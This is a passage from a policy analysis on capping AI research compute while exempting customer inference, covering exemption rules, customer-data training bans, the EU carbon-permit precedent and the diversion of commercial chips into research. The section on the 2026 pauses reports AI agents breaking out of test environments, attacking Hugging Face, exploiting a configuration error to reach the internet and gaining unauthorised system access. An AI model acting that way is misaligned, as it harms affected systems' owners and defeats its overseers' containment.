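Consumers stand to lose a lot in total, but about half of users value AI tools at $11 a month or less, which is too little to make most of them write to a legislator. The heaviest users would object much more strongly, as subscribers' complaints about paying extra for Fable 5 suggest.

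Part of the public would support a cap. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* mentions growing anti-AI sentiment among investors' worries about the listing. A group of California nonprofits has sued five developer groups, including Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that the nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and to stop AI from conducting research into such systems on its own. These limits would apply to research and new models, so today's customers could keep the services they have.

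### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have the right to receive. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Investors pay that much because they expect far higher profits later. A research limit could therefore lower the share price even while it raised current sales, if investors concluded that growth would stop sooner. Shareholders would also lose under a broad cap, and Anthropic's financing could add to their losses. Anthropic may pay Broadcom part of its rent in convertible notes, which are debts that the holder can exchange for shares. If revenue doesn't meet agreed conditions, the interest rate on these notes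 rises from 9 to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert them at 85 percent of the market price. Broadcom could then exchange $85 million of debt for $100 million of shares, at the expense of the other shareholders.

Before Anthropic's listing, some investors worried that a Democratic-led Congress might impose tougher regulation in 2027, but they still paid more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed. They may have thought strict limits were unlikely, or expected a rule that exempted commercial sales.

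Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to oppose a cap. A company controlled by its seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its compute contracts.

Shareholders can also lobby for themselves, and there will soon be many more of them. Anthropic reserved some of its share offering for small investors who buy through brokers such as Schwab and Robinhood, and the shares could join the Nasdaq-100 index after fifteen trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy them, so people saving for retirement would own part of the company without having chosen to. A legislator weighing a cap would hear from these savers as well as from the industry.

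## Exemptions for consumer and business use

A cap on AI inference would hurt particular firms and people, such as a bank whose coding agents run out of quota by noon. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk from automated AI research, but each person's benefit would be small and invisible. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. A legislator considering a cap could therefore expect many requests for exemptions and few objections to them.

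Each exemption would also give the remaining users more reason to request one, because their own cut would grow. Suppose a regulator wants to reduce inference from 60 units to 48, a cut of 20 percent. If it exempts hospitals, banks and other users who account for half the total, the remaining 30 units must fall by 12, or 40 percent. If the exemptions grow to 45 units, the remaining 15 must fall by 80 percent. The regulator can avoid these larger cuts only by letting the total rise above 48.

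### Three rules and four cases

An exemption can depend on who uses the inference, what they use it for, or how much they use. A user rule exempts whatever a developer runs for outside customers, which is also the category that counts towards the 70 percent floor. A purpose rule exempts everything except AI research. A size rule exempts small accounts, like Felipe Calero's tax in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, which starts only above a certain amount of compute. The table uses an invented threshold of $10 million a year for the size rule. About 250 of Anthropic's customers spent at least that much in the year to September 2026.

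| Case | User rule | Purpose rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank using a coding agent | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless it spends over $10 million |
| A university lab studying language models | Exempt | Under the cap, unless academic or safety research has its own exception | Exempt in most cases |
| An AI start-up buying a rival's model to build its own | Exempt | Under the cap | Exempt until it grows |
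| A developer's affiliate buying inference from it | Exempt, unless the law treats the two as one company | Depends on the affiliate's work | Exempt if it is small or splits its account |

The bank is the easiest case, and only the size rule could subject it to the cap. That would be an expensive mistake, because a bank with thousands of programmers can spend heavily on work that nobody considers dangerous. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so at least that share of its business would remain subject to the cap. The purpose rule can also go wrong if it defines research too broadly. A bank that uses the agent to improve its fraud-detection model is doing AI research in a loose sense, but this does little to advance frontier models.

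The university lab does AI research by any ordinary definition, so a strict purpose rule would restrict some of the independent work that helps people understand the risks. But exempting the lab has a drawback, because developers can read what it publishes. Calero acknowledges that limits on individual companies might not slow the field enough if progress spreads through published research. One small lab makes little difference, but a developer could pay universities to run its experiments.

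AI Futures Project proposes a rule on which models may assist AI research, and suggests a way to keep the rule's safety exception from growing. A company could do safety research only on the share of its compute whose results it must publish, so it could not relabel capability research on the rest of its compute as safety work. A similar condition for university labs would be a small burden for most of them, since they publish anyway, and it would stop a developer from using them for secret work.

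The start-up shows the biggest loophole in the user rule. It is a genuine outside customer, but the inference it buys goes directly into building another model. Two frontier developers could use the same loophole by paying to run their research agents on each other's models, and all of that inference would count as serving an outside customer. They would probably do this only under a tight cap, because each would have to show a competitor some of its work.

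The purpose rule closes that loophole, but it would hurt the start-up more than an established developer, which can keep earning money from exempt customers while its research is restricted. The size rule burdens new companies less. Calero justifies treating them differently on the grounds that a unit of computing used in frontier research does not do the same harm as one used in a start-up. But a threshold in dollars would loosen as prices fell, because $10 million would buy more inference each year. He would measure research compute in operations, including those in failed runs, partly because companies can manipulate spending figures.

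It is hard to decide whether an affiliate counts as an outsider. If a separate legal identity is enough, a developer can move its researchers into a subsidiary and sell them inference. Calero notes that company-level caps encourage this splitting and that a regulator would have to count related companies as one.

The regulator would then have to decide how much ownership makes two companies related. If Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic made them affiliates, Anthropic's sales to ordinary businesses through their clouds might count as internal use. The effect could be large, because cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. If only majority ownership counted, Google's AI researchers could use Claude as exempt outside customers. The purpose rule avoids the ownership question by exempting an affiliate's helpdesk but not its research lab.

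Some inference is neither customer use nor research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation requires roughly 20 percent as much inference as the activity being monitored. If monitoring customer use required the same proportion, a developer with 35 units of customer inference would need another 7 for monitoring. A narrow user rule would count those 7 units as the developer's own use, which would give the developer a reason to monitor less.

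The purpose rule produces the most sensible results overall but is the hardest to apply. A regulator can usually check a customer's identity from a contract and an account's size from a bill, but neither document reliably shows what the customer did with the output.

### When customer data returns to training

Even a perfect list of outside customers would not separate their use from research, because their use of a model can help train the next one. For example, when a programmer rejects a model's suggested fix and writes a better one, the AI developer's logs contain the problem, the failed answer and the correction, all of which the developer could use as training data.

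Training on customer conversations creates a problem for Calero's test of research, which counts compute as research if a company controls it and its output benefits the company's research in some way. A developer often controls the chips that serve its customers. If it also trains on their conversations, the output of those chips benefits its research, so a literal reading of the test would count much of the compute that serves customers as research compute.

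Customer logs could supply enough training data to matter. If a tenth of the 35 customer units produced logs as useful for training as data the developer would otherwise have generated itself, customers would have supplied the equivalent of 3.5 units of internal inference. For a developer limited to 30 units of research inference, that is a hidden increase of about 12 percent.

AI Futures Project proposes two bans to close this route, one on buying AI-generated data and one on training on customer data. The second would also cover any other internal data retained from serving customers.

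That ban would stop developers from training models on the corrections that users make every day, which is a common way of improving products. Developers could still read complaints, fix bugs and test new versions with volunteers. But a coding assistant's frequent mistakes with a new software library, for example, would take longer to fix. Companies that make products for specialised fields might lose most, because their users' corrections may be hard to find elsewhere.

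A literal reading of the ban could also make models less safe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that safeguards on the new Astra model would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and said the company would keep adjusting them to reduce this. The most useful examples for making those adjustments are cases where the safeguards stopped a harmless customer or missed a harmful one. Without an exception to the ban, OpenAI could change some settings by hand but could not train the safeguards on those examples.

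An exception for programs trained on customer data would have to be narrow, because a program that learns to recognise good code can also grade a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. A regulator could allow this training for programs that only block or flag activity such as cyberattacks, and forbid the use of those programs as graders.

The ban on buying AI-generated data would mostly affect suppliers. Companies that sell training examples may use AI to draft or check them, and they would have to show that people had done the work. Human work costs more and takes longer. The ban would not cover AI-written text that customers put on public websites, where a developer could collect it without buying anything. It also would not bind foreign developers, which can train their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. AI Futures Project thinks much of China's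 progress comes from distillation. An exemption for outside customers would still allow it unless the developer found and blocked the accounts involved.

Developers do not publish how much their models improve from customer data, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate how much developers lose from the bans on training with it. But without the bans, a developer could expand exempt service partly to collect training data.

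### Free permits in the European carbon market

The European Union faced similar pressure when it limited industrial carbon dioxide. Its emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps the total emissions it covers and requires each plant to surrender a permit for every tonne it emits. Companies can trade the permits, and governments at first gave nearly all of them away. The free permits made the system acceptable to industry and addressed the fear that factories would move to countries where pollution cost nothing.

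The EU will have given some industries free emissions permits for almost thirty years. Most power companies had to start buying their permits in 2013. Other industries were supposed to lose their free permits gradually, but the EU kept giving them to sectors it considered at risk of moving abroad, up to the level an efficient plant would need. These sectors produced most industrial emissions. A 2023 law would phase out free permits for products such as steel and cement between 2026 and 2034, as a charge on the carbon in imports replaces them.

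Companies that received free permits still had a reason to pollute less, because they could sell any permits they didn't use. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) found that the system led French manufacturers to cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable loss of output. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) found that power producers that lost their free permits did not generally change their emissions, although small emitters may have been an exception. Giving permits away does not appear to have weakened the cap much. A larger problem in the early years was that governments issued more permits than companies needed, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007.

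Free permits raised power companies' profits. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne of CO2 for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a one-tonne permit sells for €20. Generating electricity uses up a permit that the company could have sold, so the company has reason to charge up to €20 more per megawatt-hour even if it got the permit for free. *CO2 Cost Pass-through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60 to 100 percent of the cost of permits. At those rates, the company in this example would collect an extra €12 to €20 per megawatt-hour.

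Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* that the rules also substantially overcompensated manufacturers for the risk that they would leave. Distributing the same number of permits better could have reduced the risk of job losses by more than half.

An exemption would put AI customers outside the cap, so their use could grow without limit. By contrast, a steelworks with free permits was still inside the cap, and each tonne it emitted used up part of the fixed total. Long-distance aviation is the closer European precedent. After foreign governments and airlines objected, the EU stopped applying the system to flights to and from countries outside Europe, so the system does not limit those emissions. The EU later extended that exemption through 2026.

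A regulator could instead copy the free permits by giving developers a fixed quota for serving customers within a total limit. This would control the total but would not keep prices down. If customers wanted more than the quota allowed, developers could charge them more even though the quota had been free, much as power companies did with their permits.

Another difference Calero identifies is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, whereas the danger from inference depends on who uses it. Europe could therefore let a steelworks sell permits to a power plant, but if a bank sold its unused inference quota to a frontier research lab, the danger would rise even though the total stayed the same. Customers could be allowed to trade quotas only with each other, but that would again require distinguishing customers from researchers.

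The permits also took decades to withdraw. AI Futures Project expects a purely domestic slowdown to gain at most about a year. An exemption that took decades to remove would therefore be permanent in practice, so a regulator would need to put an expiry date in the original law.

### What stopped in the 2026 pauses

Between July and September 2026, developers briefly limited their own research while continuing to serve customers. OpenAI first did so in July, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It immediately stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

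OpenAI fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs into more secure environments. According to *Path to Astra*, it restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued to work on products for customers. OpenAI's newsletter on the slowdown, *Pacing our model development*, offered students in Ohio up to $84 million in credits for Codex, the company's coding tool. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work after it had delayed Astra, a new offering, by a number of weeks.

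OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The inference it stopped appears to have been its own, since ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) is less clear, because it describes a pause in training, evaluation and tool-based use of the company's most capable models, which could include customers' agents. A photograph with Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows people gathering for OpenAI's DevDay conference on 29 September, during the pause.

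Anthropic made a narrower cut after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed.

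Both companies set their restrictions according to whether a model was finished, what protections it had and which tools it could use, not purely according to who was using it. Anthropic's pause affected outside organisations that tested models with reduced safeguards, and its new testing rules cover them too. The rules do not cover customers of models with full safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* similarly explains that research settings are treated differently because models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

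Customers still faced some restrictions. OpenAI planned to monitor Astra in public use in much the same way as inside the company, and to stop tasks that looked unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task running through another company's software would stop.

These episodes are good evidence that a developer can stop much of its own research inference without shutting down its products, but weaker evidence that a regulator could do the same. OpenAI knew its own systems and still had to review jobs individually, with some on hold for weeks. It was also sorting jobs by security risk, so a research agent in a well-sealed environment could resume work, but a research cap would count all of that agent's computing.

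The pauses are also weak evidence of how developers would behave if customers and researchers had to compete for a smaller supply of chips. Both companies stopped research because it had become unsafe, and neither had to give up current sales to do it. Anthropic came closer to a trade-off earlier in the year, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Existing customers kept their service but had to wait for improvements, as they would under a limit on research.

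### Whether exemptions save a cap or empty it

Any limit will probably need some protection for customers to pass. The Institute for Progress wants policies that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and it warns that a public backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Such a ban would hold back both hospitals and research labs. Europe's free permits suggest that treating industry generously can get a limit started without making it useless, as long as the total still holds.

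Exempting customer inference from the capped total can easily make the cap useless. A developer with 35 units of customer inference and 25 of internal inference would exceed a cap of 30 on the two combined. If customer inference is exempt, only the 25 internal units count, and the cap no longer restricts the developer. If the regulator lowers the cap to 10, the developer must remove 15 units of internal inference. But if it can sell those 15 units to an affiliate that counts as an outside customer, its research can continue at full size.

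Letting officials grant exemptions case by case would also bring back the danger that AI Futures Project sees in risk ceilings, which is that a government could punish a company it dislikes. An agency that decided whose customers were essential could favour one developer over another. Writing the exemptions into the law would be safer, even if the law handled some unusual cases badly.

The three rules work better together. The law could exempt small accounts automatically, count affiliates as part of the developer however much they spent, and require large outside customers to declare what they use the inference for. At Anthropic, a $10 million threshold would require about 250 declarations. The bank would qualify whatever its size, and most university labs would never have to apply. The start-up would be exempt until its spending reached the threshold. A developer's affiliate would be exempt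 only for work that served outside customers. Both data bans would apply, with an exception for training safeguards.

A spending threshold would make the law more complicated than a single cap. It would also in effect limit research, since the largest users would still have to prove that they were doing something else. Enforcement would depend on recognising accounts that belong to the same user. A hundred accounts that each spent $9 million a year would fall below the threshold, though together they would buy $900 million of inference.

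## Whether commercial capacity can be moved into research

A limit that applies to research but not to serving customers leaves each developer with a commercial reserve of chips. These chips serve customers while the limit holds, but the developer could move them to research if it broke the limit or if the government relaxed or ended it. The switch can be easy because research agents also run on inference. A chip can go from a customer's request to a research agent's in a moment, often with the same model still in its memory.

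Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, and its daytime pauses in training already move chips between the two uses.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how quickly its teams found new work for reinforcement-learning chips after the company restricted its Astra model on 7 August. Over the following week, chip use on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while use on other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent. The chips moved from one kind of research to another, and none came from customers. But a developer that diverted customer capacity to research would also need to find useful work for it quickly, as OpenAI's teams did within a week.

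Chip reassignment was slower after OpenAI's emergency shutdown in July, when reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A developer can reassign chips quickly only if the software and security around them are ready for the new work.

### Capacity that is harder to move

Some chips suit serving better than training. A large training run splits one calculation among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so it needs very fast links across a whole site. Customer requests are separate, and a small group of linked chips can handle each one. A site built only for serving may therefore be a poor place to train a frontier model.

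A commercial site without the networking for final training runs could still run research agents, small experiments and the attempts that models make in reinforcement learning. Final training runs are a small part of research compute, so such a site is still useful. Networking would also matter less under a tight cap. If a rule made a developer with 100 units of compute increase the amount serving customers from 34 units to 70, the extra 36 units would come from chips previously used for research, and many of those chips would be at sites with the necessary links.

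Newer chips are especially good at running agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared the chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold a year earlier. Their capacity to run agents had grown by a factor of 4.6, while their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of AI compute, had grown by a factor of 2.6. Agents work with long documents and histories, so their performance depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory as well as its arithmetic speed.

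*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press account of the same research, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about half of the peak speed but 73 percent of the capacity to run agents. By that measure, Blackwell chips can run about 2.7 times as many agents as other chips with the same total peak speed. A developer that diverted its newest chips could therefore gain many more agents than we would expect from counting operations. However, the index measures potential, and in a test with one model a leading Blackwell chip achieved only about half of the predicted output.

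Chips that are useless for training could still be valuable for research. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading developer would run about a million superintelligent research AIs by the end of 2027 on 6 percent of its compute, mostly using specialised inference chips. That projection depended on large efficiency gains, which may not arrive on time.

Developers may also be unable to redirect the chips that cloud providers use to host their models. Epoch AI estimated that these chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. That share may have grown since. Cloud partners' services brought in an estimated 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

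The cloud provider itself could still move those chips to research. Google, for example, could stop hosting Claude and give the chips to its own AI developer, Google DeepMind. If Microsoft moved the chips it uses to host OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have little financial reason to object, because it has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from that hosting since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

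Customer contracts could also slow a transfer. A business that has bought a guaranteed amount of capacity can insist on getting it or claim compensation. Customers who pay only for what they use bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and their usage is probably easier to cut back. The company's peak-hour limits suggest that it has some freedom to ration paying customers' usage.

Lost revenue is at present a strong deterrent to moving commercial capacity into research. If Anthropic had diverted half of its customer capacity in the first half of 2026, it would have moved about $1.5 billion worth of computing. Ending free access could have supplied up to $0.64 billion of that, and the other $0.87 billion would have come from paying customers. At its average revenue per dollar spent on serving customers, Anthropic would have lost about $6 billion of sales in six months and gained about a quarter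 more research compute.

A 70 percent floor for customer use would weaken this deterrent, because developers would have to cut prices to find users for the extra capacity. Suppose a developer then diverted half of its customer capacity to research and raised prices until demand matched what was left. Its revenue would fall by only about 6 percent if the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, and by about 29 percent if it were 2. Revenue would fall by less than half in both cases because customers had wanted the diverted capacity only at a low price.

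### SpaceXAI's clusters

Computing capacity has already changed hands between AI companies. SpaceXAI built its Colossus data centres to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, then rented much of the capacity to Anthropic. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising an Epoch AI newsletter, reports that in the original deal Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The expected payments have since more than doubled. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceXAI was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone was about half of that.

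The deal shows that one frontier developer can take over another's clusters on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that chips can be moved from serving customers to research, because neither company has published what Anthropic runs on the clusters. Anthropic could use them to serve Claude's customers, which would free other chips for research.

Anthropic will soon be able to leave the contracts at short notice. If a cap reduced its need for chips, they could also go back to SpaceXAI, which wants to train its own models. A regulator that monitored only Anthropic would see that company's research compute fall but miss the increase at SpaceXAI.

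### How much research compute a diversion adds

Suppose customers use a share C of a developer's fleet and the rule permits a share R for research. If the developer diverts a fraction f of C, its research compute rises from R to R + fC. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the increase:

(R + fC) / R = 1 + fC/R

The table applies the formula to four fleets. Anthropic's shares come from its accounts for the first half of 2026, with free users counted as customers. OpenAI's are Epoch AI's rough split for 2025, based on reported figures. In the last row, the remaining 25 percent goes to published safety research, and the developer does not change that share.

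| Fleet | C | R | Divert a quarter of C | Divert half | Divert all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.13× | 1.26× | 1.52× |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25× | 1.5× | 2× |
| 70 percent customer floor | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.58× | 2.17× | 3.33× |
| The same floor with 25 percent for safety | 0.70 | 0.05 | 4.5× | 8× | 15× |

Diverting half of the customer capacity adds 26 percent to research capacity at Anthropic's present split and 700 percent under the tightest rule, a gain about 27 times as large. The larger customer share accounts for a factor of about 2 in that difference, and the smaller research share for a factor of about 13. Most of the reserve's value to a rule-breaker therefore comes from the tightness of the cap. A developer that already uses two-thirds of its chips for research has little to gain from taking more from its customers.

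The eightfold increase is relative to research compute under the cap. In a fleet of 100 units, the developer would increase its research compute from 5 units to 40, compared with 66 before the rule took effect. That would reverse more than half of the cut, but the developer would still have less research compute than one under no rule.

Two adjustments would reduce these figures. If cloud partners control 10 of Anthropic's 34 customer units, the company can divert only half of the remaining 24, which at its present split multiplies research capacity by 1.18 instead of 1.26. If published safety research also advances capabilities, as AI Futures Project assumes, the tight cap effectively leaves 10 percent for capability research, and diverting half of customer capacity multiplies that by 4.5 instead of 8.

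### What growth does to a percentage rule

A developer can also regain its research compute legally by waiting. Cutting research from 66 percent of the fleet to 5 percent reduces its compute about 13-fold, but that 5 percent grows as the fleet does. Research compute returns to its original level after about 1.9 years if the fleet quadruples every year, or about 2.3 years if it triples.

Developers' compute has recently grown at about these rates. Epoch AI finds that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown about fourfold a year. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown a little more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the recovery would take about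 2.2 years.

Growth could slow considerably because yearly capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion, as Epoch AI points out. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If a developer's fleet grew at only that rate, the developer would need almost five years to recover its original research compute. A research limit might also slow growth by reducing developers' orders for chips.

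A regulator could stop the loosening by limiting research to a fixed amount of capacity, but developers would then have more to gain from breaking the rule by diverting capacity from customers. Suppose a fleet of 100 units, with 5 for research, quadruples in a year. Under a fixed limit, research stays at 5 units, or 1.25 percent of the fleet. If customers still use 70 percent, they have 280 units, and diverting half of those would raise research to 145 units, 29 times the limit. Under a percentage rule, research would already have grown to 20 units, so the same diversion would raise it eightfold, to 160.

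### When the cap ends

When a cap ends, the whole reserve could become available for research at once. Suppose the 5 percent rule lasts for two years while the fleet grows from 100 units to 1,600. On the last day, the developer has 80 units for research. Once the rule expires, the developer may return to its old research share of 66 percent, which would give it 1,056 units, about 13 times as many.

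Without the cap, the developer would have had the same 1,056 units by then, but also better methods and models. This is a version of the overhang Calero describes, because the developer could now quickly test many improvements it had lacked the chips to try.

The design of the cap affects how large the release would be. If the regulator instead froze the whole fleet at 100 units, the developer would have only 66 for research when the freeze ended. Exempting customers preserves the revenue that pays for new chips, which lets the reserve keep growing. This drawback of the exemption has to be weighed against the service that customers would lose in a freeze. Chip makers might build up a backlog during a freeze, but they could not deliver two years of missing data centres in a day.

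Commercial customers would slow even a legal release. Customers using 70 percent of the fleet would have to give up about half of their capacity for the developer to return to its old split, and those with guaranteed capacity could refuse until their contracts ran out. Businesses that had built products on cheap inference would probably complain about the higher prices. But a developer that knew the end date could write its contracts to expire with the cap and have its experiments ready to start.

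It could also train on data it stored before the cap began. A gradual release would reduce the shock and give a government time to stop if it found a problem. To go from 5 percent to 66 percent in a year, the permitted share would have to grow by about 24 percent each month.

### How much faster research would go

If research progress were proportional to compute, eight times the compute would make research eight times as fast, and the developer could do six months of capped research in a little over three weeks. Under the square-root returns in Gan's model, research would be about 2.8 times as fast, and the same work would take about nine weeks. With those returns, a developer that obeyed the tight cap would work at about 28 percent of its original pace, while one that secretly diverted half of its customer capacity would work at about 78 percent.

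Anthropic would gain much less today from moving commercial capacity into research. With 1.26 times the compute, research would go 1.26 times as fast if its speed grew in proportion to compute, and 1.12 times as fast if it grew with the square root of compute. At the slower of these speeds, six months of work would finish less than three weeks early.

The right assumption depends partly on how easily compute can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, compute and labour were good substitutes. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were complements, meaning that more of one does little good without more of the other. The available data were not enough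 to determine which version was right.

If compute and labour are complements, researchers who work faster but can't run more experiments will soon be held back by a lack of compute. Diverted chips would ease that problem because a developer can use some to run agents and others to run experiments. Research would then be limited by the work that human researchers still do better than agents.

OpenAI surveyed people in its research organisation on what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and published the results in a November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. This is a rough measure of how staff value each input, but if losing 30 percent of the compute is as bad as losing 40 percent of the people, compute is the more valuable input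 at present.

One can turn those answers into an estimate with a standard economic formula, in which output depends on compute raised to one power and headcount raised to another. If doubling both inputs would double output, the answers imply a power of about 0.59 for compute. Eight times the compute would then make research about 3.4 times as fast with the same staff, somewhat above the square-root result. The estimate is fragile. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report on the November findings, reports 101 respondents, and they were guessing about small changes to their own teams. An eightfold change for a whole company could have quite different effects.

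Running thousands of agents in parallel has its own limits, because many may try the same idea and some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of them on work that agents can divide and two waiting for a decision or a test that nobody can speed up. With eight times as many equally useful agents, the eight weeks become one and the project takes three weeks, so it is only 3.3 times as fast. No number of extra agents could make it more than five times as fast, because the two weeks of waiting would remain.

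OpenAI's experience suggests such bottlenecks are still serious. By October, its agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them in monitoring training runs, but at only 35 percent in launching runs and 25 percent in writing code for inference systems. The company expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents take over the rest, and says compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease. So moving commercial capacity into research might help only moderately now, but much more once agents need less human attention.

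None of these estimates includes the feedback loop in Forethought's model. If the loop accelerates, diverting capacity to research early could have a larger effect than any of them, but if it slows, the gains would taper off.

### How many agents the reserve could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the total stock of AI chips could run. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of these chips, to work out how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's resulting estimate is 33 million to 171 million agents using today's most capable models. Working day and night, these agents would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion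 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

These figures measure working time, not the quality of the work. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips idle at first. The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents, but developers need many of them for training and experiments.

Suppose one developer controls a tenth of this stock and operates under the tight cap. Half of its customer capacity could run about 1.2 million to 6 million agents. Even the permitted 5 percent could run 165,000 to 855,000 if the developer used it for nothing else. A developer with a very large fleet could therefore run far more automated researchers under a tight cap than any company has human researchers.

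Customers may not want all this capacity. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 percent of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, they would need only about 4 to 8 percent of the compute to earn that. Falling prices would raise the percentage, perhaps by a lot, but there could still be a glut. Unsold chips would be the easiest part of the reserve to divert, since diverting them would not interrupt any customer's service or reduce revenue.

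Developers' own researchers, however, are quickly finding uses for more agents. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the API prices outside customers pay. Use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 a day to $23,000. Edelman and Emberson (2026), in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, find the same trend.

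If a thousand researchers each used $23,000 of inference every day, they would use $8.4 billion worth a year, which is still modest beside the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The $8.4 billion is also at customer prices, and running the agents would presumably cost OpenAI much less. But three more monthly doublings would raise the total to about $67 billion a year.

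OpenAI's agents now do about 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. That equals about two agents running nonstop per researcher, or roughly 2,000 for a thousand researchers. The hypothetical developer's diverted capacity could run at least 600 times as many agents. If its researchers' use of agents doubled every month, they could fill that capacity in nine to twelve months. But agent time at OpenAI seems to have grown more slowly than spending, rising from 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work in mid-August to 5.7 recently. If use doubled every two months instead, filling the capacity would take a year and a half to two years.

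## Keeping exempted capacity out of research

Under the shares that AI Futures Project suggests, a developer with 100 units of compute would use 70 for customers, 25 for published safety research and 5 for making its models more capable. Moving 5 units from customers to research agents would double its capability research and cut the compute serving customers by only 7 percent. An enforcer would have to detect a change that small.

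A regulator would have some time to detect exempted capacity being used for research. If progress grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a developer that used double its compute allowance for a month would gain about 12 days of extra progress, so a monthly check might be enough. Moving half of the customer capacity into research would gain almost two extra months of progress in one month, so a regulator would need to find it within days. A transfer that large would be easy to notice, however, unless the chips had no customers before the move.

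The table compares six safeguards against the smaller transfer. The timings are rough estimates because no regulator appears to have used any of these safeguards to enforce a compute share.

| Safeguard | Could it reveal 5 units moving from customers to research agents? | How soon | Cost to customers' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors | Yes, if the company's job records are complete | Days to weeks | Low, if auditors can work from job records |
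| Whistleblowers | It could reveal the practice, but probably not the amount | Whenever someone comes forward | None |
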